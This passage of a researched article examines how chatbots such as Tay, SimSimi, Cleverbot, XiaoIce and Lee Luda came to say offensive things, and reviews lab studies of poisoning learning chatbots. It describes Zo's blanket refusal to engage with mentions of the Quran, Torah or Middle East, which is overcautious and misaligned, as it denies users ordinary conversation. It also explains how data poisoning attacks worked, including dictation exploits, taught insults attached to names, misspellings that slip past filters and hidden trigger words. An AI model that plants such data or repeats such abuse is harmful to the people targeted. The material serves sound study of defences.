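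If Tay generated the sentence with a neural network, no single row would exist. Microsoft would have to compare the weights from before the launch with those in use when Tay answered. If the weights were identical, Tay had learned nothing through them. If they differed, engineers could ask both versions the same question many times, since Tay's answers to it varied, and see whether the later version mentioned Hitler more often.

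A complete set of timestamped tweets would help even without access to the system. If old data was to blame, strange and offensive replies should have appeared from the first morning at a fairly steady rate. If Tay was learning, they should have become more common during the day and followed the topics that users pushed. Dictation should have produced a jump soon after users discovered the command. Outsiders can't run this test properly because the surviving collections are incomplete and the deleted tweets were mainly offensive ones. Thomas found that hours of provocation on the first afternoon had no lasting effect on Tay. This is only a rough version of the test, but it counts against fast learning.

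Microsoft has published none of these records. Its first statement, in the version preserved in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), linked the inappropriate responses to learning. The next day Microsoft apologized and blamed an attack that exploited a vulnerability, which fits an exploitable command better than a gradual change in what Tay knew. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, later said Tay had greatly influenced Microsoft's approach to AI, and Diana Kelley, a security executive, spoke in 2019 about what the team had learned, but neither explained how the tweets came about.

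Journalists filled the gap with their own explanations of how Tay worked. Snopes wrote that Tay edited people's responses to form new sentences, but the Microsoft description it quotes doesn't mention this. Spokane Public Radio said Tay watched what others said online and repeated it. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, cited a developer who had told BuzzFeed on launch day that the more you talked to Tay, the better it could "speak to you in a way that's more appropriate and more relevant". Walker concluded that Tay drew on racist remarks when answering other people. The quote doesn't support that conclusion, because the developer described Tay adapting to the person it was talking to, which a stored profile of that person could achieve without affecting anyone else.

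### Tay in the ATLAS database

The most official version of the view that Tay learned its output from users appears in *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes the catalogue, and security teams use it to plan their defences. Its entry on Tay, titled "Tay Poisoning", classes the case as a real incident rather than a research exercise and names 4chan users as the attackers.

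It divides the attack into four steps. The attackers reached Tay through Twitter messages. They exploited a feedback loop, because Tay used its conversations as training data. They skewed that data towards racist language with the "repeat after me" function. Finally, Tay's algorithms began to generate racist language unprompted and repeated it to "innocent users".

The third step in the entry treats dictation as data poisoning. It assumes that text which passed through the command ended up in Tay's training data, a claim that Thomas published and withdrew the same day. MITRE cites four sources for the sequence: Microsoft's apology, the article in IEEE Spectrum, an entry in the AI Vulnerability Database and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*. In the apology, Microsoft acknowledges an attack but never says that dictated text changed Tay. *Incident 6* gathers 28 reports, mostly from the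 press, and contains no logs. Its reports include the apology and the Spectrum article, so these sources overlap. The Spectrum article does assert that Tay internalized what trolls taught it, and gives the Gervais answer as its example.

The entry names Microsoft as the "reporter" of the incident, but it doesn't say who wrote the four steps or what they had seen. If Microsoft's staff supplied the description of the feedback loop, they would be in a position to know, and the entry would be the nearest thing to a later technical statement from the company. But the label may mean only that Microsoft disclosed the incident publicly, as it did in the apology.

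The sequence ATLAS describes is a real danger for any chatbot that trains on unfiltered conversations, and a security team would be right to plan for it. In Tay's case, though, the only part of that sequence with good evidence is that users dictated Tay's words.

### Tay and the speed of online learning

Tay's 16 hours are how long Microsoft left the bot running, not how long Twitter took to corrupt a learning system, as people often claim. Once users knew the command, they could get an offensive tweet with only a couple of messages, and they would have needed no more if Tay's weights and stored text had been frozen at launch. No public evidence shows that either changed during the day in a way that affected what Tay told strangers.

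Tay is therefore not a confirmed case of corruption through online learning, and it can't show how quickly such corruption happens. It doesn't show that online learning is safe either. Microsoft meant Tay to improve through conversation, and the bot may have been learning too slowly for the effect to show by midnight, or in ways that the deletions hid. Users probably dictated most of the worst tweets, and old data can probably account for the well-known others. Some learning is possible but unproven.

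A much more obscure bot is a better-documented example, though the only evidence is its developer's account. Thomas quoted a programmer on the forum Hacker News whose chatbot turned "casually racist" a day or two after activation. The programmer read the logs and traced the bot's anti-Asian remarks to one particularly vitriolic user. He left the bot running to see whether it would become less racist as it picked up more words from other people. Some months later it was much less racist, but it still occasionally made racist remarks.

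## Cleverbot and SimSimi: chatbots whose replies came from users

Two much better-known chatbots, Cleverbot and SimSimi, also passed users' words on to strangers, for years and to millions of people. Their owners have described how the chatbots did this.

### How Cleverbot passed a line on

The programmer Rollo Carpenter conceived the method in 1982 and put it online as Jabberwacky, which became Cleverbot in 2006. Rettberg's *Jabberwacky* (2004) quotes a description of the early version: "It stores everything everyone has ever said". Carpenter later called Cleverbot "a conversational Wikipedia", according to Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human*.

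Suppose Cleverbot asks Anna "Do you have a brother?" and she types "Yes, and he eats paint." The program saves a row containing its question as the input, her answer as the output, and a number identifying the conversation. Later, another user, Ben, asks Cleverbot whether it has a brother. The program compares his question and the lines before it with its stored conversations, finds that Anna's fits best, and sends him her answer. It then saves Ben's reply as another row.

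For each reply, Cleverbot compares whole lines, rather than keywords, by the similarity of their text. It does this millions of times to find the past conversation that overlaps most with the current one. Existor says the bot therefore reflects, to a significant degree, the person talking to it. Someone who swears at Cleverbot should mostly get lines from other people who swore, while a polite user is less likely to see them. To reach polite users, a hostile user would first have to imitate their side of a conversation.

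The volume of chat also limited any one user's influence. In 2015 Cleverbot received roughly 4 to 7 million interactions a day, so a prankster who typed a thousand lines supplied at most 0.025% of that day's material.

Existor says the program learned each line as the user typed it, but doesn't say how soon the live service could use that line in a reply to somebody else. The Greek part of the database gives a rough upper limit on the delay. Cleverbot could not handle the Greek alphabet properly until late 2014, and by October 2015 it had nearly 40,000 Greek rows in active use, almost all of them learned from users during that time. New lines could therefore come into use within a year, and perhaps much faster.

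Only 6.5% of the unfiltered conversation that Existor had kept was also in the active database. Limits on computing power partly explain this, as do the filters, which favoured long, varied conversations and blocked swearing and explicit sexual references. The lists of forbidden strings were more complete in English than in most other languages, although English accounted for only 28.7% of use among people who spoke to the bot through a microphone in September 2015.

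Cleverbot was also vulnerable in small languages because it had little data in them. Its active database had only about 3,000 rows in Hebrew. Some 67,000 conversations in the previous year had run to 400 exchanges or more, and just eight of that length in Hebrew would have produced more rows than the bot already had. If the filters had let those rows through, one persistent person could have written half of what Cleverbot said to Hebrew speakers.

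### Teaching SimSimi

When SimSimi has no answer to a message, it openly asks the user what it should have said and adds the answer to its main database, according to *Chatbots’ Empathetic Conversations and Responses* (Chin, Baek and colleagues, 2025). Users can also enter both a message and its reply through the "teach" feature. *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform* (Song, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a study written with a SimSimi employee, reports 141.6 million taught pairs. Press accounts from 2016 describe a random choice of reply, but by the time of the 2024 study the program picked the reply whose prompt best matched the user's message.

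This makes a hostile user's job much easier than it is with Cleverbot. The user chooses the prompt that will trigger the reply, so they don't need to hold a convincing conversation or hope that a stranger will one day hold a similar one. The company knew that people took advantage of this. Its Windows app store description, quoted in The City's *The digital playground bully* (2017), warned customers that "some abusers" were making SimSimi say nasty words.

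### Thailand, 2012

SimSimi became a craze in Thailand in early 2012. Thai users taught it to swear, and it often made offensive remarks when somebody typed a name, particularly a politician's, according to The Nation's *Libel warning over sharp-tongued chat robot*. The app let people share their conversations on Facebook, so an insult could reach many people besides the user who had prompted it.

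The government reacted in early February, when the app had been popular for a few weeks. The culture minister, Sukumol Khunploem, complained that people were talking to a program instead of their friends. The information minister, Anudith Nakornthap, warned that anyone who posted a libellous reply online could face prosecution, even if the program had generated it. This put the legal risk on users who shared a reply, even if they had played no part in teaching it to the program.

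The American broadcaster PRI (2012) reported that by 3 February the developer had agreed to accept a list of Thai curse words and erase them. Siam Voices' sardonic *Foul-mouthed chat app has Thai Cultural Heralds up in arms* (2012) also mentions an agreement to remove offensive words and phrases. Some later accounts say that Thailand banned the app, but none of the reports from PRI, Siam Voices and The Nation describes a ban.

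Erasing curse words would have stopped the swearing but only part of the trouble over politicians, since a reply like "He takes bribes" contains no curse word in Thai or English. The bot also swore less consistently than the outcry suggests. When PRI's reporter called it fat to provoke it into cursing, it replied with a weeping emoticon.

### Ireland, 2017

By late March 2017 SimSimi was the most downloaded app in Ireland, and schoolchildren were using it to leave anonymous insults about one another. Cliona Curley of the charity CyberSafe Ireland explained in TheJournal.ie's *Controversial 'bullying' app SimSimi goes offline in Ireland* that a user could teach the app a name it didn't recognise and attach any remark to it, and "everybody would see it as soon as they mention your name".

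One mother told TheJournal.ie that she had found "vile comments" about her daughter. The company said it would need 15 days to deal with her request, but offered her three other ways to have words deleted. Schools wrote to parents, and Harry McCann, the 18-year-old founder of the Digital Youth Council, said the app seemed to exist only to insult and demoralise people.

SimSimi had stopped talking to Irish users by 29 March. *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users*, in The Irish Times, reported that people could still download the app, but it answered every message with "I do not talk in Ireland for a while". A researcher at Dublin City University's anti-bullying centre told the Wexford Echo (2017) that this was followed by a changing quotation, often about being nice to others. The company didn't answer The Irish Times' questions, so its reasons can only be inferred.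 Children in Northern Ireland could still use the app, and the BBC's *SimSimi* reported warnings there from schools and police in County Down.

The app was apparently unavailable in Ireland only temporarily. Webwise later updated its guide for parents to say that Irish children under 16 were not allowed to use it, which suggests that older users there could.

People had typed in SimSimi's replies, so a child who got a cruel and accurate answer about herself had probably been insulted by somebody she knew. The company gives the same explanation when the bot threatens somebody or claims to be watching them through the camera. Some of the alarm about the app rested on a misunderstanding. A campaigner quoted in the BBC's *Anti-bullying campaigners call for a ban on chatbot app SimSimi* thought it was especially dangerous because they mistakenly believed its artificial intelligence gathered information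 from young people's Facebook and Twitter accounts.

### One insult, from entry to deletion

In a hypothetical case, a pupil opens the teach feature and enters a classmate's name, "Ciara Nolan", as the prompt and "Nobody can stand her" as the reply. The program saves the pair as a row. Because the reply contains no swear words, it gets past both a filter that looks for bad words and the setting that lets users switch bad words off.

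The next day a boy from another school types "Ciara Nolan". Nobody else has taught the bot anything about her, so the one row containing the insult is the best match, and he sees the insult every time he asks. He wouldn't have seen it if he had typed "hello", because it is attached to a different prompt. A reply attached to "hello" would have been one of many the bot could choose from.

Ciara hears about it, types her own name into the chatbot and reports the answer as cyberbullying. A moderator deletes that answer's row from the database. The bot can no longer give the reply to anyone, and its other answers don't change. Nobody has to retrain the bot or restore an old copy.

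After the deletion, SimSimi again has no reply for "Ciara Nolan", so it may prompt the next person who types her name to supply one. She can prevent this with the Name Protect Tool, a setting described by Webwise that stops other users from teaching SimSimi replies about a name. Using it beforehand would have been better, but a child who has never opened the app has no reason to know that the tool exists. If a classmate has also taught replies to "Ciara N." or to a nickname, somebody must find and report those too.

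Cleverbot's operator could make the same kind of repair. A victim can't easily find a hostile line there, because it surfaces only in a conversation that resembles the original. But each row carries the number of its conversation, so once somebody has found one such line, the operator can find and delete the others from the same conversation. SimSimi says it acts against the account that created a reported reply, so it too can presumably trace a row to its author.

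### Cleaning a whole table

Repairing a single entry takes seconds, so the 15 days in the Irish mother's case were presumably due to a queue of requests, whose length depends on how much abuse people teach. Song and colleagues examined 40,152 English pairs that users had taught SimSimi between 2019 and 2021. Ten other users had judged each pair in return for credit in the app, and by their votes 25.38% were offensive. This figure measures what people tried to teach and doesn't show how often the bot repeated it.

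Rating all 141.6 million pairs this way, with ten raters per pair and five seconds per rating, would take nearly a thousand working years. An operator therefore has to rely on reports, which arrive after the harm, or on software. When neither keeps up, it can suspend the service in a whole country, as SimSimi did in Ireland.

SimSimi has since used software as well, and has published a "Deep Learning Bad Sentence Classifier" on its GitHub page. In the live conversations that Song and colleagues studied, the bot refused to answer 319,059 messages (5.1% of the total), giving a stock line such as "I will not answer that sentence". Users tried to get round 8.4% of these refusals by changing a few characters, such as writing "sûck" for "suck", and nearly three-quarters of those attempts got a proper reply. The same trick would presumably help users teach the bot insults, since a filter that misses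 a misspelled word in a question would also miss it in an answer.

*A Safe Collaborative Chatbot for Smart Home Assistants* describes Safebot, a chatbot that learns replies from users, lets them flag malicious ones, and tries to catch rewordings of those. It converts each sentence into 512 numbers, which are similar for sentences with similar meanings. Before saving a new reply, it compares the reply's numbers with those of every reply flagged so far, and rejects it if the match is close. If users had flagged "Nobody can stand her", Safebot would probably also reject "Everyone hates her". An insult unlike any flagged before would still get through, and a false match could block a harmless reply.

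It is hard to judge such a table as a whole from a few conversations. The Next Web's *This obscure Korean bot has quietly turned into a swearing machine* (2016) reported, based on its writer's own chats, that most of SimSimi's replies were extremely rude or even racist. Chin and colleagues used data from the company to study messages about low moods from users in five countries between 2016 and 2021. Of 3,108 replies, 77.7% were supportive in ways that therapists recommend, such as showing empathy or asking an open question. Both findings can be right because each reply in the table belongs to a prompt, so people can add abusive replies to some prompts while the replies to "I'm sad" stay kind.

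### Waiting for the bot to improve

After his bot turned racist within a day or two, the programmer deleted nothing and waited for it to improve, which it mostly did over some months. This is weak evidence, because he published no logs and the vitriolic user may have left. How the bot worked is also unknown, since he described it only as random bits of code cobbled together, as quoted on Exploring Possibility Space.

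Dilution would explain the recovery, though. If one user wrote 100 of the 1,000 lines a bot has learned, his share is 10%. Once other people have brought the total to 10,000, his share is 1%, but the bot will still produce one of his lines now and then, as this one did.

Dilution works only when the chatbot can choose other people's lines instead of the bad ones. A chatbot that draws on its whole vocabulary for every reply may recover this way, and so may the answers to "hello" in a reply table. But the table has no other reply to Ciara Nolan's name, so SimSimi would still give the same answer after taking in another hundred million pairs on other subjects.

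## XiaoIce and Lee Luda

Microsoft's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce reused its users' conversations for years without failing as Tay did. The South Korean chatbot Lee Luda was insulting minorities within three weeks of its launch, although its developer said it had not yet learned anything from its users. The two cases therefore test whether learning from the public is enough to ruin a chatbot and whether a chatbot can go wrong without it.

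### How XiaoIce chose a reply

Microsoft launched XiaoIce on 29 May 2014, and within 72 hours people had added it to 1.5 million group chats. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), written by four Microsoft employees, explains how it worked. The paper reports 20 million active users in August 2015, 150 million a year later and 660 million in July 2018, by which time versions of XiaoIce also ran in Japan, India, Indonesia and the United States.

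When Tay came out, XiaoIce made ordinary conversation by retrieving existing lines, as Cleverbot did. It gained a neural network that composes replies only in August 2017. From then on, the candidates for each reply included up to 400 answers from a database of paired messages and replies, up to 20 written by the network, and up to 400 sentences retrieved from public lectures and news quotations.

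A ranking program scored each of these on how well it fitted the user's last message, the conversation so far and XiaoIce's persona, an affectionate 18-year-old girl. For an answer from the paired database, it also compared the user's message with the one that the answer had originally followed. The program was trained on 50,000 dialogues in which people had rated the replies from 0 to 2. When a user wrote about failing an exam, "Don't worry, try it next time" got a 1, and "At least you don't have to wonder if you can pass" got a 2.

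XiaoIce then picked at random among the candidates that scored above a set threshold. If none did, or if the user's message contained something improper, it used a line written by staff, such as "let us talk about something else".

### What it took from its users

The paired database began with exchanges from social networks, forums and news comments. After the launch, Microsoft added XiaoIce's own conversations, which came to more than 30 billion pairs by May 2018, or some 20 million a day. By then, 70% of XiaoIce's replies came from those past conversations. In a test, human judges rated stored replies higher than those the network composed. A version that only retrieved replies got the lowest mark 35.0% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a version that only composed them.

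Zhou and colleagues don't say whose lines XiaoIce reused. If it stored users' messages with its own answers, it was reusing its own words, and an abusive user had supplied only the prompt. But if it stored its own lines with users' answers, it could repeat one user's words to a stranger. They also don't say how soon a conversation entered the database. XiaoIce clearly practised continual learning, but it may have done so in batches, so its record is little evidence about strict online learning.

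Microsoft first removed pairs with personal information, spelling mistakes or inappropriate content, and kept only those in which the answer was empathetic and suited the persona. These filters were much stricter than a list of banned words and would probably have stopped an insult like "Nobody can stand her". As with Cleverbot, a hostile line that got through could appear only in a similar conversation. It also had to score well against hundreds of others and be picked in the random draw.

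The persona test can't explain XiaoIce's whole record, because it relied on software that Microsoft released in July 2018, more than four years after XiaoIce launched. Microsoft may have had a simpler version earlier, but Zhou and colleagues don't describe one. They also give no figures for how much bad material any of the filters caught or missed.

### Why XiaoIce lasted

XiaoIce mostly talked to people in chat apps, where a nasty reply reaches far fewer people than on Twitter. This would explain why the public saw few bad replies, but not why the bot gave few of them, since all users drew on the same database. XiaoIce also wasn't very private, since it was in group chats from its first week, and by August 2015 users had publicly posted more than 6 million of their conversations with it.

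XiaoIce's users may have been kinder than Tay's, which is roughly what Neff and Nagy inferred when they compared the two chatbots. Some were still hostile. In one long conversation that Zhou and colleagues reproduce, a user calls XiaoIce stupid, shameless and a liar, and it answers that it is "a kind liar". Microsoft also knew that many people in China swear and bully online, because it chose the persona by sorting millions of users according to whether their conversations contained swearing or bullying. It modelled XiaoIce on the polite users, most of them young women. XiaoIce seems never to have faced a crowd of people sharing a working exploit, as Tay did when 4chan users spread "repeat after me". That may have been luck, or XiaoIce may have had no such exploit.

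Chinese censorship probably helped too, by removing some political material from the forums that filled the database and by making users careful. XiaoIce still got into political trouble in the summer of 2017, when Tencent removed it and another company's bot, BabyQ, from its messaging service QQ. XiaoIce had told users that its "China dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping's, was to go to America, and BabyQ had expressed little enthusiasm for the Communist Party. XiaoIce later sidestepped questions that contained politically sensitive terms.

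A Chinese user might have typed the remark about America, and a database of users' chats could easily have supplied it. It could also have come from a web forum, and nobody has published a record that would show the source. Even the 2018 filter would probably have let it through, since it is cheerful and suits an 18-year-old. A test for warmth doesn't detect every reply that can get a chatbot removed, and what counts as a bad reply depends on who controls the platform.

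Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, had much the same audience as Tay. It launched on the messaging app Kik in December 2016 and spread to GroupMe, Facebook Messenger and Twitter. Microsoft closed it in stages between March and September 2019. Zo's survival shows that American users don't inevitably ruin a chatbot in a day, but it was much more cautious than Tay. It would talk about Christianity but refused to engage with any mention of the Middle East, the Quran or the Torah, even a friendly one.

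Avoiding topics in this way made Zo look prejudiced, and it didn't always work. In July 2017, during a conversation about healthcare, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was very violent. A rule triggered by sensitive words in the user's message can't stop the bot from bringing up the subject itself. Microsoft may have tightened the rules after that, because the best-known complaints about Zo's refusals date from 2018.

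Editorial control is the most convincing of these explanations because it directly limits what a chatbot can say, whoever is talking to it. But Zhou and colleagues never ran XiaoIce without its filters, so nobody knows how much the filters helped. XiaoIce does show that a chatbot can reuse an enormous quantity of its users' chat for four years without becoming offensive as Tay did.

### Lee Luda's three weeks

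Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched Lee Luda (also written Iruda) on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. The company had tested the bot with some 2,000 people for about six months and banned biased and violent words that came up. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, admitted in *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Chea, 2021) that this was not enough, because 820,000 people then talked to Luda. One tester told VICE, in *AI Chatbot Shut Down After Learning to Talk Like a Racist Asshole*, that what followed had been "predictable".

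The first scandal was about how users treated Luda. On 30 December a post about sexualizing her appeared on Arca.live, a forum used mostly by men, according to Oh's timeline in *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*. Others wrote guides to making the bot a "sex slave" and posted screenshots to prove the guides worked. Luda blocked sexual keywords, so people used euphemisms, as Choi reported in *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy*. In *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied chats that users had posted between 1 and 8 January and found verbal attacks and hostile attempts to trick the bot. But people post the chats they want to show off, so this sample can't show how most of the 820,000 users behaved.

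Luda said it "really hates" lesbians and finds them disgusting. In other chats it used a racial slur for Black people and answered a question about trans people with "Yuck, I really hate them", as The Next Web reported in *Chatbot shut down after saying it 'really hates lesbians'* (2021). Oh adds that it expressed dislike when users asked what it thought of pregnant women.

Kim defended the bot on the company's blog on Friday 8 January, writing that he had expected people to abuse it and that no list of keywords could block every improper conversation. *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages* (Chea, 2021) reports that the company had apologized and suspended the service by Monday 11 January, although Chea's later interview dates the suspension to 12 January. Luda had been online for 19 or 20 days, nearly two weeks of them after the post on Arca.live.

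### Where Luda's words came from

Kim's blog post also addressed the comparison with Tay, which Korean commentators had been quick to make. He wrote that Luda "will not immediately apply the conversation with the users to its learning system", in the translation in The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021). Human labellers would first review the material and mark what was acceptable to say. Choi reported that Kim said he didn't know exactly how Microsoft had trained Tay, but thought it had learned directly, without such a step, and that this had led to its downfall.

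Scatter Lab planned to retrain Luda in batches, with human review. The training material would include users' hostile messages, and the company expected to apply the first results before the end of March 2021. Kim was still describing this as a plan three days before Luda was suspended. Unless he was misleading the public, users had not changed Luda's weights or its stock of replies by the time its replies caused a scandal.

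Kim had an obvious interest in saying so, but South Korea's privacy regulator independently established where Luda's replies came from. Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analysed people's private messages on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. Science of Love used them to estimate how fond a couple were of each other. The company trained Luda's language model on about 9.4 billion of these messages from some 600,000 people. It also put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database, and Luda answered users by selecting one of them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, an article on the regulator's decision.

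A woman who had told her boyfriend that lesbians disgusted her could thus have written Luda's answer years before anyone spoke to the bot. The regulator was investigating privacy and didn't trace particular insults to particular messages, so this is an inference, though a strong one. Users could still steer Luda towards the worst lines in the database. In one exchange Choi describes, the user asked Luda why it was sensitive about lesbians and why it disliked them. A program that selects a fitting reply to that question will tend to pick one written by somebody who did dislike them.

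Users may also have affected their own later conversations. Oh describes Luda as remembering details from earlier chats. That memory may be part of what the people who wrote the sexual guides meant by training Luda. There is no evidence that one user's efforts changed what Luda said to another.

Reports at the time often blurred the source of Luda's hate speech. The Korea Herald's summary said that users taught it to Luda, and VICE's title said that Luda had learned to talk that way. But Luda most probably learned it from private messages that Scatter Lab chose to use. Lee Jae-woong, the founder of the internet company Daum, was more accurate when he wrote that the main problem was the company, not the users who abused the bot. He thought Scatter Lab should have filtered out hatred from the start.

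Scatter Lab prepared for what it took to be Tay's failure by arranging for people to check what users typed before Luda learned from it. But it let Luda draw its replies from 100 million messages that nobody could have checked in the same way. One person spending five seconds on each message would need about 70 working years to read them all.

Luda is good evidence that a chatbot can make hateful statements publicly without learning from the public. It also counts against one explanation for XiaoIce's survival, that its conversations were private. Luda talked to people privately on Messenger, and screenshots still made it a national scandal within three weeks.

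Comparing the two bots can't show how dangerous learning from users is, because too much else differed. XiaoIce started with public web pages and Luda with couples' private messages. They ran in different countries under different rules, and XiaoIce's developers had years to improve their filters, while Luda's had less than three weeks. Without filters, XiaoIce might have become offensive, as Tay did, and Luda might have become worse if it had added its users' sexual and hateful messages to its database every night.

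### Starting again

Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that Scatter Lab decided on 15 January 2021 to discard Luda's entire database and conversation model once the official investigations ended. By August the company said it had erased both. Scatter Lab wouldn't have needed to do this for hateful replies alone, because it could in principle have deleted them one by one, as SimSimi's moderators do.

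The privacy problem affected every row of the data and the model's weights. Scatter Lab hadn't removed or encrypted names, telephone numbers and addresses before training the model, and Oh writes that Luda disclosed some people's personal details to strangers. Kim told Chea that the company had stripped all letters and numbers from the database, and that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were "either manipulated or mosaics". The regulator also found that the company had posted 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, containing 22 first names and 34 locations.

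Scatter Lab argued that its customers had agreed to this because its apps' terms mentioned "New Service Development". The regulator did not accept that as consent. On 28 April 2021 it ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900), according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). The penalty was for misusing personal information, including that of about 200,000 children under 14, not for what Luda said about lesbians.

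For the new version, Scatter Lab asked the users of Science of Love for consent again and trained Luda to compose its own sentences. For example, Kim said, if the data contained "I'm still doing this", the bot would say "I'm working hard". Rewording protects the person who wrote the original but doesn't remove insults, so the company also had three people judge whether material was discriminatory. Kim said one person's judgement was too subjective, because "I don't like that person" can be harmless or hateful depending on what came before it.

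Luda 2.0 came out in late 2022, nearly two years after the suspension, but the dispute over the old data continued. On 12 June 2025, a Seoul court ruled for a group of users who had sued, and rejected Scatter Lab's argument that training the bot was scientific research and needed no consent, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court awarded the users between 100,000 and 400,000 won each (about $73 to $290). Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July, Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*.

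## Laboratory attempts to corrupt a learning chatbot

Researchers have trained small chatbots in the laboratory on different amounts of hostile chat to see how much it takes to corrupt them. They know exactly which lines they planted, and they can question a chatbot before and after it trains on them. Nobody could run Tay or Luda again with more or fewer hostile users, so those cases can't show how much hostile chat was needed.

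### One retraining on hostile conversations

Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*. They were motivated by Tay, which they took to be an example of dialogue-based learning, in which a chatbot is periodically retrained on its own recent conversations with users. It is unproven that Tay learned this way, but Hancock and colleagues had described such a system in detail, and the experiment followed their method.

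The researchers attacked two chatbots, both tiny by today's standards. They built one, DD-BART, by training a language model with 140 million weights on 13,118 conversations from websites for learners of English. The other was a version of Facebook's original BlenderBot with 400 million weights, which its developers had trained on conversations chosen to show empathy, knowledge and personality.

Weeks and colleagues used other chatbots instead of people as the users. These held 24,000 ten-turn conversations with each of the two bots. In a set share of the conversations, called the injection rate, a program also played a hostile user and was abusive on every turn it took. The researchers then retrained each chatbot once, on 60,000 examples of what users had written. They left out the chatbot's own lines so that it wouldn't learn to repeat its mistakes. They then sent each chatbot 1,000 ordinary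 prompts and 1,000 abusive ones, and used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to count the toxic replies. They ran the whole experiment five times and averaged the results.

These are the percentages of toxic replies when an abusive chatbot wrote the planted lines:

| Injection rate | DD-BART, abusive prompts | DD-BART, ordinary prompts | BlenderBot, abusive prompts | BlenderBot, ordinary prompts |
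|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 1% | 9.6 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 37.8 | 3.4 | 24.4 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 60.5 | 22.0 | 40.1 | 7.6 |
| 40% | 66.5 | 35.4 | 42.9 | 8.7 |

At an injection rate of 1%, only about one in 800 of DD-BART's replies to a polite user was toxic, so the user would hardly have noticed a change. When a user insulted it, nearly one reply in ten was toxic. Injecting random insults from a collection of tweets, instead of lines that fitted the conversation, raised that share to 13.8%. At an injection rate of 30%, however, the random insults had much less effect than the fitting lines, and produced toxic replies to only 1.5% of ordinary prompts.

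DD-BART thus learned to respond to abuse with abuse well before it became abusive unprovoked. A developer who sent only friendly messages to the version retrained at 1% would have found nothing wrong and released it.

BlenderBot resisted corruption better than the other chatbot, but mostly with polite users. It still gave toxic replies to 40% of abusive prompts at an injection rate of 30%, or 43% when the planted lines came from another source. Weeks and colleagues suspect that its training on empathetic conversations protected it. That is plausible, but the two chatbots also differed in size, training settings and the chatbot that played their users, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

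The true rates were probably higher than the table shows, because the classifier missed about a third of toxic text and rarely flagged harmless text. But the abusive prompts were unusually provocative, because they came from Reddit exchanges in which someone had replied to abuse with more abuse.

The toxicity rate before poisoning can also depend heavily on the classifier and the prompts. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) sent a million comments from 4chan's /pol/ board to an even smaller, unpoisoned BlenderBot, and about 8% of its replies were toxic. Most of these toxic replies were to non-toxic comments. The 0.6% baseline in the table therefore applies only to the experiment reported there and is not a typical rate for chatbots of the time.

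Weeks and colleagues also planted a hidden trigger, a word that made the otherwise polite chatbot abusive. At an injection rate of 10%, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 75% of prompts containing the word and to 1.3% of ordinary prompts. A developer who didn't know the word would probably not have found the problem by testing.

### Filters that miss things

The obvious defence is to filter out hostile lines before training. At an injection rate of 30%, this filter cut DD-BART's rate of toxic replies from 60.5% to 5.9% for abusive prompts and from 22% to zero for ordinary ones. Adding a second filter on the chatbot's replies lowered the rate for abusive prompts to 5.4%.

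The filters did worse when the attackers disguised their wording. In those tests, with the training filter alone, 36.7% of replies to abusive prompts and 8.0% of replies to ordinary prompts were toxic. With both filters, the rates were 18.2% and 1.7%.

The results against undisguised abuse somewhat overstate how well the filter worked, because Weeks and colleagues used the same classifier to filter the training data and to score the chatbot's replies. An insult that the classifier couldn't recognize would have passed into the training data, and if the chatbot later repeated it, the reply would have been scored as harmless. Google's moderation tool Perspective provides a fairer test because it wasn't used to score the replies. With Perspective as the filter, 10.9% of replies to abusive prompts were toxic, and that was after the researchers had made it more sensitive. At the recommended setting,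 it caught just 17.3% of the planted abuse.

A filter also has to be trained on the kinds of abuse it will face. When the researchers trained one on insults alone, leaving out threats and other categories, it caught 70% of DD-BART's planted lines, down from 97%.

Several members of the same team later designed a defence that allows for such misses, described in *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026). The defence first uses a language model trained to refuse harmful requests to check whether each training conversation is safe to continue, and flags those that fail. It then replaces the hostile reply in each flagged conversation with a harmless one, so the chatbot still learns how to respond to that situation. After ordinary training, a further round of training on both versions makes the harmless reply more likely and the hostile one less likely.

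This last step can help with abuse the filter misses. Suppose it flagged "Nobody can stand her" but not "Everyone hates her". The chatbot would learn some hostility from the second line, but the extra round would train it to prefer kind remarks to cruel ones in similar conversations. Cheruvu and colleagues report that the method still reduced toxicity when the classifier's detection rate for one kind of abuse had dropped by as much as 85%. They also tested it in dialogue-based learning, against attackers trying to evade it. The method still needs a filter that catches some abuse, and it doesn't try to remove hostility the model had before the new training.

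### When a few hundred examples are enough

Every chatbot in the 2023 experiment trained on 60,000 examples, so an injection rate of 1% always meant up to 600 hostile examples. The results therefore can't show whether the share or the number of hostile examples mattered. If the share matters, it takes a hundred times as many trolls to corrupt a chatbot with a hundred times as many users, but if the number matters, the same small group is enough.

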